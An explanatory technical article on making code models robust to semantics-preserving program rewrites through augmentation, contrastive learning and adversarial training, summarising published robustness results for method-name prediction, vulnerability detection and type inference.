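# Training code models to treat equivalent programs alike: augmentation, contrastive learning and adversarial training

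## What it means to train a code model for invariance

A code model is a neural network trained on source code. Programmers use such models to complete unfinished lines, search large code bases, find duplicated functions and flag security holes. The same computation can be written in many ways, and code models are often sensitive to the differences. For example, renaming a variable in a function may change the model's output. One remedy is to train the model on many equivalent versions of each program so that it learns to treat them alike. Since about 2020, researchers have tried several methods, which differ in the versions they choose and in how they use them in training.

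The Python function below adds up the even numbers in a list. It is a shortened form of the running example in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

Here it is with a variable renamed:

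```python
def f(nums):
    uq = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            uq += n
    return uq
```

With the for-loop turned into a while-loop:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums):
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        i += 1
    return total
```

And with dead code, meaning code that never runs:

```python
def f(nums):
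    total = 0
    if False:
        total = 99
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

All four return 6 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. A model is invariant to these rewrites if its output is the same for all four. If an invariant vulnerability detector labels the first one safe, it must label the others safe too, and an invariant search engine must place all four at the same spot in its index. An invariant model can still be wrong, for example if the detector gives all four functions the same incorrect label.

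Real models fall short of this. Pei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, reordered statements that do not depend on each other and had models predict the function's name. The prediction changed in 18% of cases for CodeLlama and 43% for GPT-4. Those models are old now, but newer ones have the same problem. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from the end of 2025, predict what short Python programs return. Gemini 3 was right on every program in the LiveCodeBench benchmark in its original form, but on only 68.1% after variables were renamed. These percentages seem to be out of the whole benchmark, so a program that has no variant of a given kind counts against the score. That explains little of Gemini 3's drop, because GPT-5.2 reached 98.5% on renamed programs, so nearly all of them must have had a renamed variant. Both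 models fell much further when the rewrite changed a loop, but part of that drop may come from programs without a suitable loop to change.

### Transformations and their preconditions

A semantics-preserving transformation, or "transformation", rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. Pei and colleagues define behaviour by inputs and outputs, so the rewritten code must produce the same output as the original for every possible input. Applying one or more transformations to a program produces a variant, which behaves like the original because each step preserves behaviour.

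No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same on every possible input. Researchers therefore either argue in advance that each rewriting rule preserves behavior or run the variants against tests. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used tests, keeping a variant if it passed the benchmark's assertions. A variant that passed could still behave differently from the original on inputs that no assertion covers.

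Tools usually apply transformations to a program's abstract syntax tree (AST), in which each node stands for an operation or statement and its children stand for its parts. Plain search-and-replace on the text would fail because renaming `i` to `k` would also turn `if` into `kf`. Python's standard library module for working with these trees, described in *ast — Abstract Syntax Trees*, has a function that parses source code into a tree, a "transformer" class that walks the tree and swaps nodes, and a function that turns the result back into source code. To rewrite `x += 1` as `x = x + 1`, for example, a tool looks for an augmented-assignment node with the target `x`, the operator "add" and the value 1, and replaces it with an ordinary assignment node whose value is an addition node with the children `x` and 1.

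Working on the tree keeps the grammar right. It does not keep the meaning right, and many rewrites that look harmless hold only under a precondition. Take the for-to-while rewrite. In C-like languages the rule turns `for (init; p; inc) {B}` into `init; while (p) {B; inc}`, which moves the increment to the end of the loop body. Now suppose that the body contains `continue`, the statement that skips the rest of the current round. The same thing happens in Python:

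```python
# before
for n in nums:
    if n % 2 != 0:
        continue
    total += n

# after
i = 0
while i < len(nums):
    n = nums[i]
    if n % 2 != 0:
        continue
    total += n
    i += 1
```

At the first odd number, the second loop returns to its start before increasing `i`, so it runs forever. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, apply the rule only to loops without `continue`, and their tools check for it. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, a review of 45 studies, omit this condition and say that exchanging a for-loop for a while-loop guarantees unchanged functionality. A Python for-loop can also go through objects that have no length or numbered positions, and the `len(nums)` version crashes on those. He and colleagues don't use loop rewrites for Python.

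The second faulty rewrite is the one from the tree example, `x += e` into `x = x + e`. For numbers it is safe. For a Python list with a second name it is not:

```python
a = [1]
b = a
a += [2]       # b is now [1, 2]

a = [1]
b = a
a = a + [2]    # b is still [1]
```

This difference is deliberate. In *PEP 203*, the proposal that added `+=` to Python, Wouters (2000) specified that the operation changes the existing object in place wherever the object supports it. The longer form builds a new list and assigns it to `a`, while `b` still refers to the old one. Python's manual entry, *Augmented assignment statements*, therefore describes the rewrite as having a "similar, but not exactly equal effect". In C and C++, He and colleagues restrict the rewrite to variables of primitive numeric type. Python syntax trees contain no declared types, so in Python they rewrite every `+=` and accept some errors.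 They expect the errors to affect a small share of their programs but did not measure it. The programming-contest solutions they use to test their models contain mostly simple arithmetic on numbers, for which the rewrite is safe, but their pretraining code comes from a different collection.

### How often published transformations are faulty

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, set out to reuse existing transformations and ended up measuring their quality. They found 94 different transformations in 28 publications, 25 of which included variable renaming. They wanted to use a vulnerability dataset in C and C++. Nineteen publications came with code, and four of those offered several transformations for C or C++, which left 39 transformations. They ran each one on functions from the dataset and inspected up to 20 results by hand.

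Twenty-three of the 39 changed what the code did. One of them moved the declaration of a loop variable into the loop:

```c
/* before */
unsigned i;
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();

/* after */
for (unsigned i = 0; i < 10; i++) foo();
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) bar();
```

After the rewrite, `i` exists only inside the first loop, so the second loop uses an undeclared variable. Another tool renamed variables without accounting for assembly code embedded in the function. Hort and colleagues dropped a transformation at its first error, so the count of 23 does not mean that these tools usually fail. Many of them probably worked on the data they were written for. But training sets are large, so even a tool that fails on one function in twenty would add many false pairs.

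Pairs wrongly labelled as equivalent do damage because the model is trained to treat them alike. If a rewrite introduces a bug, the model learns to ignore the difference between the buggy and correct versions, which is the difference a bug detector needs to recognise. Whether a rewrite counts as equivalent can also depend on the task. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a manual check of 63 transformations found 58 equivalent to the original. The other five changed only how the code handles a null pointer. In the compression library c-blosc2, for instance, a missing compressor name crashed the original program but selected a default after the rewrite. The study counted these five as equivalent too, because its test input never triggers the case. That is defensible for one fixed input, but the same five would be mislabelled as training data for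 a model that looks for crashes.

Hort and colleagues applied the 16 remaining transformations to the 2,732 functions of the test set and gave the variants to two vulnerability detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART. The detectors' predictions changed in 49% of cases, about the rate that unrelated guesses between two labels would produce. This is startling because the most widely applicable edits only involved whitespace, comments and dead code, and the result needs replication before anyone relies on it. They also tried to fix the detectors without retraining by combining the predictions for a function and its variants. This lowered VulBERTa's accuracy from 64.7% on the original code alone to 52.5% at best, which is one reason to look for invariance in training instead.

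### When the output should change

Invariance suits tasks whose answer describes what the program does, such as classification or clone detection (deciding whether two programs do the same thing). It is the wrong goal for a model that writes code. Suppose a model must supply the missing last line of `f`. The right completion is `return total` for the original function and `return uq` for the renamed variant. An invariant model would write `return total` for both, which in the variant refers to a variable that does not exist.

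What the task calls for here is equivariance: when the input changes, the output changes in the matching way. He and colleagues write the condition as

q(T(x)) = M_T(q(x))

where x is the program, T the transformation, q the model and M_T the change that T calls for in the output. In the example, T renames `total` to `uq` throughout the input and M_T does the same to the completion. If T turns the for-loop into a while-loop, the last line should stay as it is, and M_T changes nothing. Invariance is the special case in which M_T always changes nothing.

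A model can also combine the two properties. Pei and colleagues built a network that computes one vector per statement. Swapping two independent statements swaps their vectors, so this computation is equivariant. The average of the vectors does not depend on their order, so a prediction made from it is invariant.

### Three ways of training on variants

Much of the work on invariance concerns encoders, models that turn a program into a vector. Comparing two vectors takes little compute, so encoders are useful for search and clone detection. CodeBERT, the usual baseline, has about 125 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model. As is common, it was pretrained on a large body of code without human labels, then fine-tuned on a smaller labelled set for one task, such as functions marked as vulnerable or safe.

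The standard way to pretrain encoders is masked language modelling (MLM). The text is split into small units called tokens, and the model learns to predict hidden tokens (typically 15% of them) from the rest. If one `total` in the function `f` is hidden, the model can infer it from the other two. A model can get good at this by tracking names while largely ignoring what the function computes. According to He and colleagues, this kind of pretraining makes encoders sensitive to surface tokens.

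Data augmentation is the simplest of the three methods. It adds transformed copies of the training programs to the training data and gives each copy the label of its original. With one variant T_i(x_i) for each program x_i with label y_i, training minimises

L = (1/n) Σ_i [ ℓ(m(x_i), y_i) + ℓ(m(T_i(x_i)), y_i) ]

where m is the model, n the number of programs and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. Both terms compare an answer with the label. Neither compares the two answers with each other, so invariance comes about only as a by-product of being right on both. Pei and colleagues object that the transformations and their combinations are too numerous to list, and that even a complete list would not guarantee invariance to the rewrites on it. Their own network does carry a guarantee, but it covers only the reordering of statements. The training methods give up the guarantee and can in exchange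 use any rewrite that somebody can program.

Contrastive learning trains a model to place the vectors of equivalent programs (positive pairs) close together and those of different programs (negative pairs) far apart. It needs no labels, because a positive pair can be made by transforming a program without changing its behavior, so it can be used during pretraining on any available code. A faulty transformation is particularly harmful here, because it teaches the model to treat different programs as equivalent and there are no labels to correct the error.

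Augmentation typically draws variants at random, and the model already handles many of them. Adversarial training keeps the labels but searches for the variant that currently causes the model the largest loss and trains on that one. This search has to be repeated as the model changes, so adversarial training takes the most computation per training step of the three methods.

### Measuring robustness

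Standard accuracy is performance on the original test set, in whatever metric the task uses. Robust accuracy is performance on a transformed test set, and it can be much lower. In tests by He and colleagues, CodeBERT had to identify which of 250 programming problems a Java program solved. It was right 97.8% of the time on the original programs and 65.8% of the time after six successive transformations. The tester may pick variants at random or search for the most harmful one, and searching normally gives a lower robust accuracy.

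Robust accuracy does not measure invariance directly, because gains on some programs can hide losses on others. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of hardware code, therefore separately counts answers that go from correct to wrong. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's results, SemCoder, a model with seven billion parameters, predicted the right output for 48.0% of the original programs and 62.4% of the renamed ones. For 23.6% of programs, its prediction was correct only after renaming, so it was correct both times for 38.8%. Although overall accuracy rose, about a fifth of the answers that had been correct became wrong.

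The choice of transformations matters as much as the metric. In *Understanding the robustness of transformer-based code intelligence via code transformation*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested 27 transformations for Java and 24 for Python on completion, summarisation and search. Inserting or deleting code and changing identifiers hurt performance most. But renaming raised SemCoder's score, as noted above, so no single ranking of harmful rewrites holds across tasks and models.

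For a model trained on variants, the main thing to know about a robust accuracy is how the test transformations relate to those used in training. There are three levels:

| Level | What the test contains | Example, after training on renaming and for-to-while separately |
|---|---|---|
| Seen transformation | A kind of rewrite used in training, on new programs | Renaming |
| Unseen composition | A new combination of rewrites that were each used in training | Renaming and for-to-while in the same program |
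| Held-out transformation | A kind of rewrite absent from training | Inserted dead code |

A model can do well on seen transformations by learning the marks that a particular tool leaves. If all the dead code in training sits under `if False:`, the model can just ignore whatever follows those words. This still works when seen transformations are combined, because the words are still there, although the program as a whole looks less familiar. It fails when the dead code sits under `if 1 == 0:`, or when the test reorders statements instead. The training loss does not constrain the model's output on held-out transformations, so a gain there has to come from something more general than the training rewrites. That makes held-out transformations the hardest of the three tests, though not necessarily the one with the lowest score. A whitespace change not seen in training may do less harm than six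 familiar rewrites applied together.

He et al. trained on single transformations and tested at the middle level, on all six at once, and they claim invariance only to that family of rewrites. A held-out test is stronger evidence of invariance when the new rewrite differs more from those used in training. Converting while loops to for loops, for example, is a mild test for a model trained on the reverse. Common practice narrows the choice of rewrites further. Of the 45 studies that Asgari et al. reviewed, 86.5% renamed identifiers and 64.5% inserted dead code, but only 6% replaced a library call with an equivalent one, a change that programmers often make.

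## Adversarial training against sequences of program edits

An attacker can combine several edits to fool a code model. They can rename a variable, insert a print statement and wrap the result in an error handler, and the program will still do its job. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, trained models to withstand such attacks. Their models take the body of a method (a function that belongs to a class) as input and predict its name. For the function `f` that adds up even numbers, `sum_even_numbers` would be a good answer. Training data is plentiful because programmers have already named their methods. The right answer also stays the same when the body is rewritten without changing what it does.

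The usual score for name prediction is F1, which gives credit for partly correct names. If the model predicts `sum_numbers`, both words are correct (a precision of 1), but they are only two of the three words in the real name (a recall of 2/3). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.8, or 80 on a scale from 0 to 100.

### The k-adversary and the min-max objective

A k-adversary applies k transformations to a program, one after another. It chooses both the transformations and their details, such as the new name for a variable. Let S_k(x) be the set of all variants of the program x that it can reach in this way. Training then looks for the model weights w that solve

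min_w E_(x,y) [ max_{x' ∈ S_k(x)} ℓ(m_w(x'), y) ]

where y is the correct name, m_w the model with weights w, ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer and E the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the adversary's choice of the most damaging variant. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it runs on these variants. Data augmentation has a randomly drawn variant where this formula has the maximum.

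Image researchers had already trained classifiers with the same objective. Their adversary changes pixel values by tiny amounts, so it can follow the gradient of the loss in small steps. Program edits can't be made in small steps, because a program either has a print statement or doesn't.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the adversary's search problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size, a class that includes all of NP. However, the proof allows the number of edits to grow with the program, up to n^m edits for a program of size n, so it has little relevance to sequences of one or five edits. Short sequences are hard to search because there are so many possibilities for each program at each point in training. Eight transformations give 8^5 = 32,768 possible sequences of five. Most edits also need a new word,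 and with a vocabulary of 10,000 there are 10^20 ways to choose five words for just one of those sequences.

### Sketches with holes

Ramakrishnan and colleagues solved this by splitting the search in two. The choice of transformation and where to apply it does not depend on the model, so they generated the transformed programs once, before training, and left a hole wherever a transformation needs a new word. A program with such a hole is called a sketch. Only filling the hole depends on the model, so that step happens during training.

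They used eight transformations:

| Transformation | Where the hole is |
|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | The new name |
| Rename a parameter | The new name |
| Rename a field of an object | The new name |
| Replace a Boolean constant | Inside the replacement, e.g. `"HOLE" == "HOLE"` for `true` |
| Insert a print statement | The printed text |
| Insert dead code | The name of an unused variable |
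| Wrap the body in a try-catch block | The name of the caught exception |
| Unroll one round of a while-loop | No hole |

Seven of the eight transformations let the adversary choose a word, so it attacks mostly by introducing misleading vocabulary. None of them reorders statements or replaces one kind of loop with another. Adding a print statement doesn't strictly preserve semantics, because it changes the program's output. That does little harm when the task is to predict a method's name, since a method that sums even numbers should have the same name if it also prints a word. The same transformation would be a poor choice for training a model to predict a program's output.

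Take the print statement as an example. Applied to `f`, it gives this sketch:

```python
def f(nums):
    print("HOLE")
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

To choose the word, the adversary uses the model's own gradients. A neural network looks up each token in a table of learned vectors. The lookup is equivalent to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Unlike a word, a one-hot vector consists of numbers, so the loss has a gradient g with respect to it, with one entry per word in the vocabulary. To a first approximation, putting word b in place of word a changes the loss by

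g_b − g_a

The most damaging replacement is therefore the word with the largest entry in g. One backward pass scores the whole vocabulary, whereas trying every word would take one run of the model per word.

Suppose the vocabulary has four words, with made-up entries of −0.4 for `total`, 0.1 for `item`, 0.7 for `sort` and 1.2 for `load`. The adversary writes `print("load")`. A model trained on many methods named `load_file` or `load_data` may now predict a name that starts with `load`. Training it on this variant with the correct name, `sum_even_numbers`, teaches it to give the printed word less weight.

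The approximation holds only for small changes. Replacing a word is a larger change, so the chosen word is not always the most damaging one. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) applied to code models a token-replacement method from HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers. To deal with the approximation's errors, the attack checked the model's answer after each replacement and tried again if it had failed. One target was code2vec, an earlier network for naming methods. Renaming `array` to `ttypes` in a sorting method changed code2vec's answer from `sort` to `contains`, with 99.97% confidence. Of the methods that code2vec had named correctly, only 6% kept their correct name under the attack, compared with 34% when the new names were random and the number of tries was the same. However, the attack made only one edit per program, either renaming a variable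 or adding an unused one.

### The training loop

With the sketches ready, training goes as follows:

1. At the start of each pass through the training data, the adversary fills the holes in all sketches with a gradient step on the current model.
2. For each batch of programs, it compares the eight transformations and keeps the one with the largest loss.
3. The model then trains on a weighted sum of the loss on the original programs and the loss on the chosen variants, with the weighting parameter set to 0.4.

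Keeping the originals in the sum ensures that the model continues to train on ordinary code. The training is only a rough version of the min-max formula with k = 1, partly because steps 1 and 2 are shortcuts. By the end of a pass, the words in the holes are fitted to an earlier version of the model, and the transformation that is worst for a batch may be harmless for many programs in it. The adversary also edits random places in the program instead of searching for the most vulnerable one.

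### What seq2seq gained

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two Java and two Python datasets, which they limited to 150,000 examples, and on two kinds of network. Seq2seq, a general-purpose design, takes the code as a sequence of tokens and generates the name word by word. Code2seq, then the leading network for this task, also uses the structure of the syntax tree.

They compared normal training, data augmentation, and two versions of the adversarial loop, one that fills the holes with random words and one that uses gradients to choose them. These results are for seq2seq on csn/java, the Java part of the public CodeSearchNet collection, against a 1-adversary that uses gradients.

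| Training | Standard F1 | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.3 | 17.2 |
| Data augmentation | 32.6 | 21.4 |
| Adversarial, random filling | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| Adversarial, gradient filling | 37.8 | 32.8 |

A single edit cuts the normally trained model's score by almost half. After adversarial training with gradients, the loss is about an eighth. Augmentation also trains the model on transformed programs, but it recovers only 4.2 points. The published version of *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Henkel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports that robust training beat augmentation in all its evaluations, not just those on this dataset.

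More surprisingly, the gradients contribute little, since random filling already provides 12.9 of the 15.6 points that separate normal training from the full method. The adversary's choice of transformation seems to matter much more than its choice of word. The transformations differ a lot in the damage they cause. Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2020), in *STRATA*, list the scores of a code2seq model from the original experiments: 41.4 on untouched Java code, 38.9 after renaming a variable, 33.6 after inserting a try-catch statement, 31.2 after inserting a print statement, and 24.6 when the adversary may choose the worst transformation for each program. Augmentation draws its transformations at random, so it includes many of the milder edits.

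### Why the score on ordinary code went up

Robustness training usually lowers accuracy, but here standard F1 rose by 5.5 points. Random filling raised it by 5.8 points, so the gradients can't be the reason for the gain.

A possible explanation comes from image recognition. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on datasets of different sizes. With few training images, adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary images, most clearly for handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added data, and eventually the adversarially trained models became less accurate on ordinary images than normally trained ones. They suggest that adversarial variants act as especially useful extra data when real data is scarce. They also show, for a simple artificial task, that a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and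 accuracy on adversarial ones can persist even with unlimited data, because some cues that help on ordinary inputs are easy for an adversary to manipulate.

Scarcity is a plausible explanation for code too. Programmers invent names, so many words will appear only a few times in 150,000 methods, and a model can easily learn accidental links between a variable name and a method name. Variants with misleading words would break those links. But augmentation also supplies variants, and it raised standard F1 by only 0.3 points. If scarcity is the explanation, then either the variants must also be hard, or something else in the adversarial loop, such as the fresh words in every pass, must be responsible.

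Other results are consistent with the scarcity explanation but don't settle it. Yefet and colleagues trained code2vec adversarially on more than 16 million Java methods, about a hundred times as much data, and its F1 on ordinary code fell by about 5 points. However, they measured this only on methods that the original model had named correctly, so the original scored 100 by construction and the new model could not score higher. A direct test would be to train seq2seq on growing portions of that collection. If scarcity is the cause, the gain should shrink and perhaps turn into a loss.

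The rise also does not occur in every network. In a comparison by Springer and colleagues, code2seq scored 36.3 on ordinary Java code with normal training and 36.7 with the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues.

### Why code2seq gained less

Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robustness far less for code2seq than for seq2seq, even though code2seq uses the syntax tree, which separates a program's structure from its wording. Plain augmentation had little effect on code2seq, changing its robust F1 by between −1.2 and +0.7 points depending on the dataset.

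They conjecture that the cause is how code2seq reads the tree. It represents a program by paths, each running from one leaf of the tree up to a common ancestor and down to another leaf. In `f`, one such path connects the `total` in the first line with the `total` in the last. This representation could make the network vulnerable to inserted statements. A tree with 20 leaves has 190 pairs of leaves. A print statement adds two leaves, `print` and the text, which brings the total to 231 pairs. The inserted statement makes up 9% of the leaves but is involved in 18% of the paths. Since code2seq uses a sample of the paths, the new ones also replace some of the old ones.

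Syntax trees do not make models fragile in general. *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2022) compared Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with and without syntax trees as input. On Java code completion, inserting or deleting statements lowered the score by 10.6% for the model that read only tokens and by 3.3% for the one that read the tree. The tree model was also more robust to most other transformations. It read the tree as one long sequence of nodes, not as paths, so the result fits with the conjecture that the paths cause the fragility. However, all of the models were trained without adversarial training, and a model that is already robust can still gain little from it.

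### From one edit to five

All of the training above used single edits. To test whether it also protects against longer sequences, Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked the same models with a 5-adversary. On csn/java, the normally trained seq2seq model's F1 fell to 9.8. The model trained against single edits scored 29.7, only 3.1 points lower than against a single edit.

This finding is useful in practice because it is feasible to use eight sketches per program but not 32,768. The experiment tested unseen compositions of transformations but not held-out transformations, which researchers later tried on vulnerability detectors. The 5-adversary was also weak, since it took the worst of only ten sequences sampled from the 32,768. A full search would probably have lowered both scores.

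In the 2022 version, Henkel and colleagues also tested how well the models generalised to code from sources not used in training. The robust models did better than the normal ones on such code when it was in the training language, but had no clear advantage when it was in another language.

### Stronger and different attackers

A robust F1 is only as informative as the attack behind it, and two later attacks exposed gaps in this one. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, first replicated the original F1 results and then removed one of the shortcuts. Their adversary optimises the place of the edit as well as the word. They measured how many of the words in correctly predicted names the model got wrong after one edit, on Python programs that it had named perfectly before:

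| Training of the seq2seq model | Attack at a random place | Attack at an optimised place |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.9% | 30.3% |
| Adversarial, random places | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Adversarial, optimised places | 12.7% | 13.8% |

Training at random places cut the stronger attack's success by more than a third. But training against the stronger attack protected better in both columns, so adversarial training could provide more robustness than the original method had. The first column is less favorable to the original method than its own F1 figures are. Training against the random-place attack reduced that attack's success only from 19.9% to 18.0%, probably in part because the attack was mild in this setting. It edited one random place and did not compare all transformations, so there was less damage to prevent.

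When Srikant and colleagues chose both the place and the word at random, none of the 2,800 programs lost a single correct word. This result is hard to believe, because random names broke about two thirds of code2vec's correct predictions in tests by Yefet and colleagues. Those tests used a different network and allowed several tries per program, but these differences hardly account for a rate of exactly zero.

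The other attack, by Springer and colleagues, does not use the gradient of the loss at all. They noticed that words of medium-high frequency in the training data tend to get longer vectors than rare words and the very commonest ones, and that words with long vectors sway the model's answer more. Their attack picks a random local variable and renames it to one such word repeated five times, along the lines of `loadLoadLoadLoadLoad`. On a code2seq model trained by the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, they got these F1 scores:

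| Model | Ordinary code | Words chosen by gradient | Repeated frequent word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.3 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 36.7 | 34.2 | 24.0 |

Against words chosen by gradient, the trained model does almost as well as on ordinary code. Against the other attack, it gains 2.8 points but remains far below its normal score. Renaming local variables is a seen transformation for this model, but the training protected it only against the names that one particular adversary tends to choose. Each hole received one word during training, and a name that repeats a word five times probably affects the network much more strongly than anything the model had learned to resist. "Seen" is therefore a loose label for any transformation that involves a free choice of words, and a good score against some choices may hide a weakness to others.

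*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of language models for code, describes adversarial training on transformed examples as the main emerging defence against disguised malicious code. It warns that models trained this way may do worse on ordinary code and may fail against new attack strategies.

As a blunter defense against renaming, Yefet and colleagues also trained a version of code2vec in which a single "unknown" symbol replaces every variable name, so no renaming can affect it. It scored 90.4 on the methods that the original model had named correctly, compared with 95.0 for their adversarially trained model, which resisted the renaming attack in only 69% of cases. Hiding every name also discards information that is often useful. Bielik and Vechev, who worked on adversarial training for type inference at about the same time, looked for a way to hide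 only part of the program.

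## Type inference: adversarial training with limits on what the model reads

JavaScript programmers don't have to say whether a variable holds a number, a string or something else. TypeScript, an extension of the language, lets them add these types, and a type inference model predicts the ones they left out. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, trained such models to withstand edits. Their example is a function that extracts the red part of a colour code such as `#ff8800`:

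```javascript
(hex, radix) => {
  v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
  red = v >> 16;
}
```

The model should label `hex` as a string and `radix` and `v` as numbers. In the paper's example, renaming `hex` to `color` makes the model label this parameter as a number and the result of `substring` as a Boolean. The model still labels `v` correctly, but with much less confidence.

Type inference allows more edits than most tasks because an edit can change what the program does, as long as the types the model has to predict stay the same. Besides renaming variables and inserting dead code, Bielik and Vechev make edits that change the program's behavior, such as replacing 2 with 7 or `"get"` with `"load"`, and adding parameters to functions.

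### Adversarial training alone

They first applied the min-max objective from the last section to five networks. One is an LSTM, which reads the syntax tree as a sequence of nodes. Another, DeepTyper, is an earlier type inference model that also links variables with the same name. The other three, GCN, GGNN and GNT, are graph networks. The dataset had 3,000 programs. They trained on a third of them, which contained about 140,000 labelled positions.

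Training used 20 random sets of edits per position, and testing used 1,300. Robustness is the percentage of positions at which the model predicts the right type for every variant tested.

| Network | Accuracy, normal training | Robustness, normal training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2 | 44.9 | 87.5 | 51.9 |
| DeepTyper | 88.4 | 52.4 | 87.1 | 55.1 |
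| GCN | 82.6 | 49.1 | 81.9 | 49.3 |
| GNT | 89.3 | 47.4 | 88.3 | 50.0 |
| GGNN | 86.7 | 52.1 | 86.1 | 57.9 |

Adversarial training added at most 7 points of robustness and lowered each network's accuracy by about a point. The gains for GCN and DeepTyper are not clearly larger than the variation between training runs. These results are much weaker than the one for seq2seq, whose score under attack nearly doubled.

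Bielik and Vechev blame the amount of code that the networks read. Each prediction depends on the whole file, which can be up to 3,000 tokens long, so an edit on any line can change any prediction. A single edit to a program is also more disruptive than a slight change to a pixel.

The training adversary was probably part of the problem too. It chose edits at random and made 20 attempts, compared with 1,300 in the test. Srikant and colleagues later found that training against a stronger adversary gave better protection for method names, so a more thorough search might have helped here as well.

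### Abstaining when unsure

Their first addition lets the model decline to answer. The model normally chooses among nine labels, one of which means "some other type". Bielik and Vechev add a tenth label, "abstain", and train with the loss

ℓ = −log(o · p_y + p_abstain)

where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the right type, p_abstain the probability that it gives to abstaining, and o a payoff factor. The loss works like a bet. Probability placed on the right type counts o times, probability placed on a wrong type is lost, and probability placed on abstaining keeps its value.

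Suppose the model places 0.6 on one type and 0.4 on abstaining. With o = 9, the loss is −1.76 if the type is right and 0.92 if it is wrong, compared with 0 for abstaining completely. Placing probability on a type therefore lowers the expected loss even when the model is fairly unsure. With o = 1, the loss is 0 if the type is right, no better than abstaining, and still 0.92 if it is wrong.

Bielik and Vechev start training with o at 9 so that the model learns to predict types, then lower o to 1 so that it abstains from predictions it sometimes gets wrong. If o started at 1, the model could reach the lowest possible loss by always abstaining. After training, they choose a confidence threshold that reaches a target accuracy, and the model gives no answer below that threshold.

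Once the model can abstain, a position counts as robust if, on every variant, the model either predicts the right type or abstains. This makes the task easier, since recognising a doubtful case is easier than finding its type.

### Removing edges from the program graph

The second addition limits what the model can read, and it works only for graph networks. The graph's nodes are the nodes of the syntax tree. Its edges connect neighbours in the tree, different uses of the same variable, and return statements with their function. The network passes information along these edges, so a node can't influence a prediction if it has no path to the place where the prediction is made. To predict that `parseInt` returns a number, the model only needs to read a call with that name and two arguments. If the graph has no path from `hex` to the place of this prediction, renaming `hex` can't change the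 result.

The choice of edges must not depend on the whole program either, or an edit could affect a prediction by changing which edges remain. Bielik and Vechev therefore keep or remove entire kinds of edge. A kind consists of the edge's own type and the syntactic types of the two nodes it connects, such as a tree edge between a call and an identifier. Names play no part in it. They look for the set α of kinds that solves

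minimise Σ |α(x)| subject to Σ ℓ(f(α(x)), y) ≈ Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

where f is the model, α(x) the graph of program x with only the edges in α, and |α(x)| the number of those edges. In words, they want the fewest edges that leave the loss about the same. Trying every set of kinds would take too long, so they solve a related problem:

1. For each prediction, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every node's vector. The larger the gradient, the more the node matters.
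2. Each node above a threshold becomes a source that sends out flow in proportion to its importance. The node whose type the model predicts becomes the sink, where all the flow must arrive.
3. Each kind of edge gets a capacity, a whole number that limits how much flow an edge of this kind can carry. A standard solver for integer linear programs finds the smallest total capacity that lets all the flow through, in less than a second.
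4. They remove every kind with capacity zero, train the model adversarially on the smaller graphs, and repeat the procedure until the graphs stop shrinking.

The solver guarantees a path from every important node to the prediction, but it does not guarantee that the loss stays the same. Whether it does depends on how well the gradients measure importance. Some useless edges also remain, because a kind of edge that matters in one place stays everywhere.

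A single set of edges doesn't suit every prediction. The type that `parseInt` returns doesn't depend on its arguments, but the best clue to the type of `radix` is that it is the second argument of `parseInt`. Bielik and Vechev therefore train several models in sequence. They add the first model's high-confidence predictions to the program, then train the next model on the remaining positions, with its own set of edges. The next model can use the types already filled in. For example, the type of `v` is easy to predict once the program shows that `parseInt` returns a number. Training takes longer, however, because the models have to be trained one after another.

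### Results with and without abstention

They tested the full method on two of the graph networks. The version without abstention adds a final model that must predict a type wherever the earlier ones abstained.

| Network | Positions without an answer | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGNN | None | 87.7 | 67.0 |
| GNT | None | 86.6 | 62.3 |
| GGNN | About 70% | 99.80 | 99.01 |
| GNT | About 70% | 99.93 | 99.98 |

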